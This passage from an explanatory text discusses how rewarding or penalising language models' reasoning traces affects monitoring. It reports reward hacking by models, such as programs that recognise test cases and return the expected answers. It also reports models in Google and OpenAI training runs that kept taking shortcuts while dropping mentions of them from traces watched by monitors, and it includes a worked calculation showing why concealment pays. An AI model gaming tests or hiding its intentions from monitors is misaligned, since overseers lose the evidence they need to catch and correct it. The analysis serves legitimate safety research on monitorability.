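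Teaching pupils to draw tables might also help some of them think. If the share who think the problem through rose from 50% to 60%, tables would appear in 91% of portfolios instead of 90%. The scores would be almost the same as if nobody's thinking had improved, so the state would need other evidence, such as pupils' work on an unfamiliar problem, to find out whether it had.

Vermont's problems had several causes, and only some involved optimisation, meaning that people changed their behaviour to get better scores:

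| Problem | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Raters disagreed | Differing standards and a difficult scoring task |
| Pupils got unequal help and time to revise | Uncontrolled conditions |
| Teachers chose tasks to fit the rubric | Optimisation |
| Teachers gave pupils a similar task beforehand | Both |

Stecher and Mitchell concluded that teachers gave individual help mainly because they believed it was good teaching, not because they felt pressure to raise scores. The help would have made scores hard to compare even if no one had cared how high they were. The motive for having pupils practise on a similar task is less clear. Giving pupils an easier problem first is ordinary good teaching, but one teacher who reworded tasks and changed the numbers began doing so because just discussing the problem hadn't produced "the results that I needed".

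Supervising the work would have dealt with the unequal help but would not have stopped teachers from rejecting useful tasks that didn't fit the rubric. More consistent scoring could even have encouraged teachers to reject them, because following the rubric would have earned higher scores more reliably.

Developers of language models can control the conditions much better than Vermont could, but optimisation is much stronger. Vermont's teachers responded over a few years to scores that had few direct consequences. Training can adjust a model thousands of times towards whatever the judge rewards, including an accidental preference, such as one for the thinking-out-loud style in the chess experiment.

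### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A model that takes a shortcut earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning trace. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and in the passage Cheng quotes from it, Google says the run was small and not part of any model it released.

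During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who relied on the words alone would have thought the penalty was working. The increase in those features also makes the rise in unmentioned shortcuts, from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total, more serious.

If the 26% increase is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the numbers would be roughly:

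| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts increased fourfold while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. At the end, the traces still disclosed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, but presumably more briefly or in different words. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the trace caused the decline, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

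The model didn't need a plan to deceive anyone. Suppose that a successful shortcut earns 1 point and the penalty for a detected one is 2 points. The judge detects 80% of the shortcuts that the trace mentions but only 20% of the others. If giving up on the task earns nothing, the expected rewards are:

shortcut mentioned: 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6

shortcut not mentioned: 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

no shortcut: 0

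Training will therefore favour unmentioned shortcuts. If the judge could detect 60% of them, their expected reward would be 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, and training would favour taking no shortcut. So the penalty discourages shortcuts only if the judge can detect enough of them from the solution alone, and a judge that can do that has much less need to read the trace.

OpenAI penalised coding agents for shortcuts that a monitor had found in their reasoning traces. Light training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much training they kept taking shortcuts and hid their intentions.

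Letting judges read traces during training doesn't always have such a clear effect. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that judges had been able to read traces during parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It published evidence that this hadn't made the traces less useful for monitoring, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed. The damage probably depends on how strongly the reward favours a particular kind of trace, and for how long.

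### DeepSeek's objections and a narrower reward

DeepSeek had more practical reasons for not relying on process reward models, which it listed among its unsuccessful attempts when it described R1's training in January 2025. It found a single step hard to define in general reasoning, where a model may plan, guess and go back over earlier work. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect on a large scale. A model in training would also learn to exploit the process reward model's mistakes, so developers would have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

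Later researchers had more success by using process reward models for a narrower task. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one only to find the first wrong step in solutions with wrong answers, then rewarded the correct steps before it. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening steps made up 34% of the solution on average.

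The method builds on a common form of training in which a model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If one of four attempts is right, outcome rewards give it 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. The wrong solutions score below average, so training makes every step in them less likely, including any correct ones.

Now suppose that the first third of each wrong solution is sound, and that this part earns a reward of 0.5. After averaging over the length of each solution and then over the four attempts, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting the averages gives:

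| | Outcome rewards | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| Sound opening of a wrong solution | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Remainder of a wrong solution | −0.25 | −0.375 |

The model can now learn to keep the sound opening and change what comes after it. It can also learn from a problem even when all four attempts at it fail, whereas outcome rewards would treat those attempts alike. On several sets of mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues' method consistently did better than outcome rewards and earlier ways of using process reward models. They used models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show that the method would help with a leading model.

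Liu and colleagues also tested how valuable the sound openings were. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 of its attempts, but solved the problem at least once when it continued from the sound openings of those attempts. Extra attempts alone could explain some of these successes, because the model continued each opening 32 times, which could give it about 1,000 more attempts at a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 32 times in a row almost three-quarters of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

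Their method avoids some of the problems DeepSeek raised. The process reward model has to find only one error, and a right answer always earns at least as much as a good opening. But on a problem the model being trained can't solve, it might earn the reward by correctly restating the question, which is easier than making progress. The method also gives no follow-through credit for sensible steps after a mistake.

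Giving a small share of the reward for the right answer can also make step rewards work better. The very small model that Palandye and colleagues rewarded only for steps wrote longer traces than the one they rewarded for answers, despite a penalty for excessive length. Although its training rewarded steps that matched the reference solutions, only 64% of its steps did so on a 45-question sample, compared with 77% for the answer-rewarded model. When the researchers gave steps 90% of the weight and the final answer 10%, the match rose to 84%. The share of well-formed traces rose from 22% with step rewards alone to 60%, and accuracy on the full test was only slightly lower, at 61.1%.

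### Whether to reward traces at all

People who favour rewarding steps argue that sound steps generalise. A model that finds the right constant in an inequality by trying a few numbers may fail on the next problem, but a model that has learned a valid argument can reuse it. The evidence for this is reasonably good in mathematics, where process supervision has reduced faulty reasoning in some experiments and raised accuracy in others.

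People who want to leave traces unrewarded care more about what they can learn from them. A model has less reason to write a misleading trace if developers don't reward traces for looking good. This is one reason Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor traces fragile. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), they asked developers to create standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's traces, publish the results, and consider them alongside the model's abilities when deciding whether to train or release it.

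TNW also reported that traces from OpenAI's Astra were harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. This doesn't show that anyone had rewarded Astra's traces, because they were also unusually short, and having less to read could make monitoring harder.

These two positions conflict less than they appear to, because rewarding valid mathematics has a different effect from penalizing admissions of misconduct. Training that replaces a false line of algebra with a true one improves the solution, whatever the model did internally. But if training removes the sentence "I'll just return the expected answer" and the model still returns the expected answer, the work is no better and the reader has lost evidence of the misconduct.

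Rewarding valid steps still has a drawback. A model could learn to guess an answer internally and write a tidy proof for the judge, much as Clara did with the friction problem. The proof would be useful in itself but wouldn't help much in detecting sabotage.

Developers could avoid some of this conflict by treating the trace as ungraded rough work. They would ask the model for a separate proof, reward it for valid steps in that proof, and never show the judge the trace. The rewards would probably still influence the trace somewhat, because the same network writes both and habits it learns in proofs could carry over. Rewarding a model for admitting shortcuts would not be a simple solution either, because it could learn to admit to shortcuts it hadn't taken, or to take minor ones so that it could admit them.
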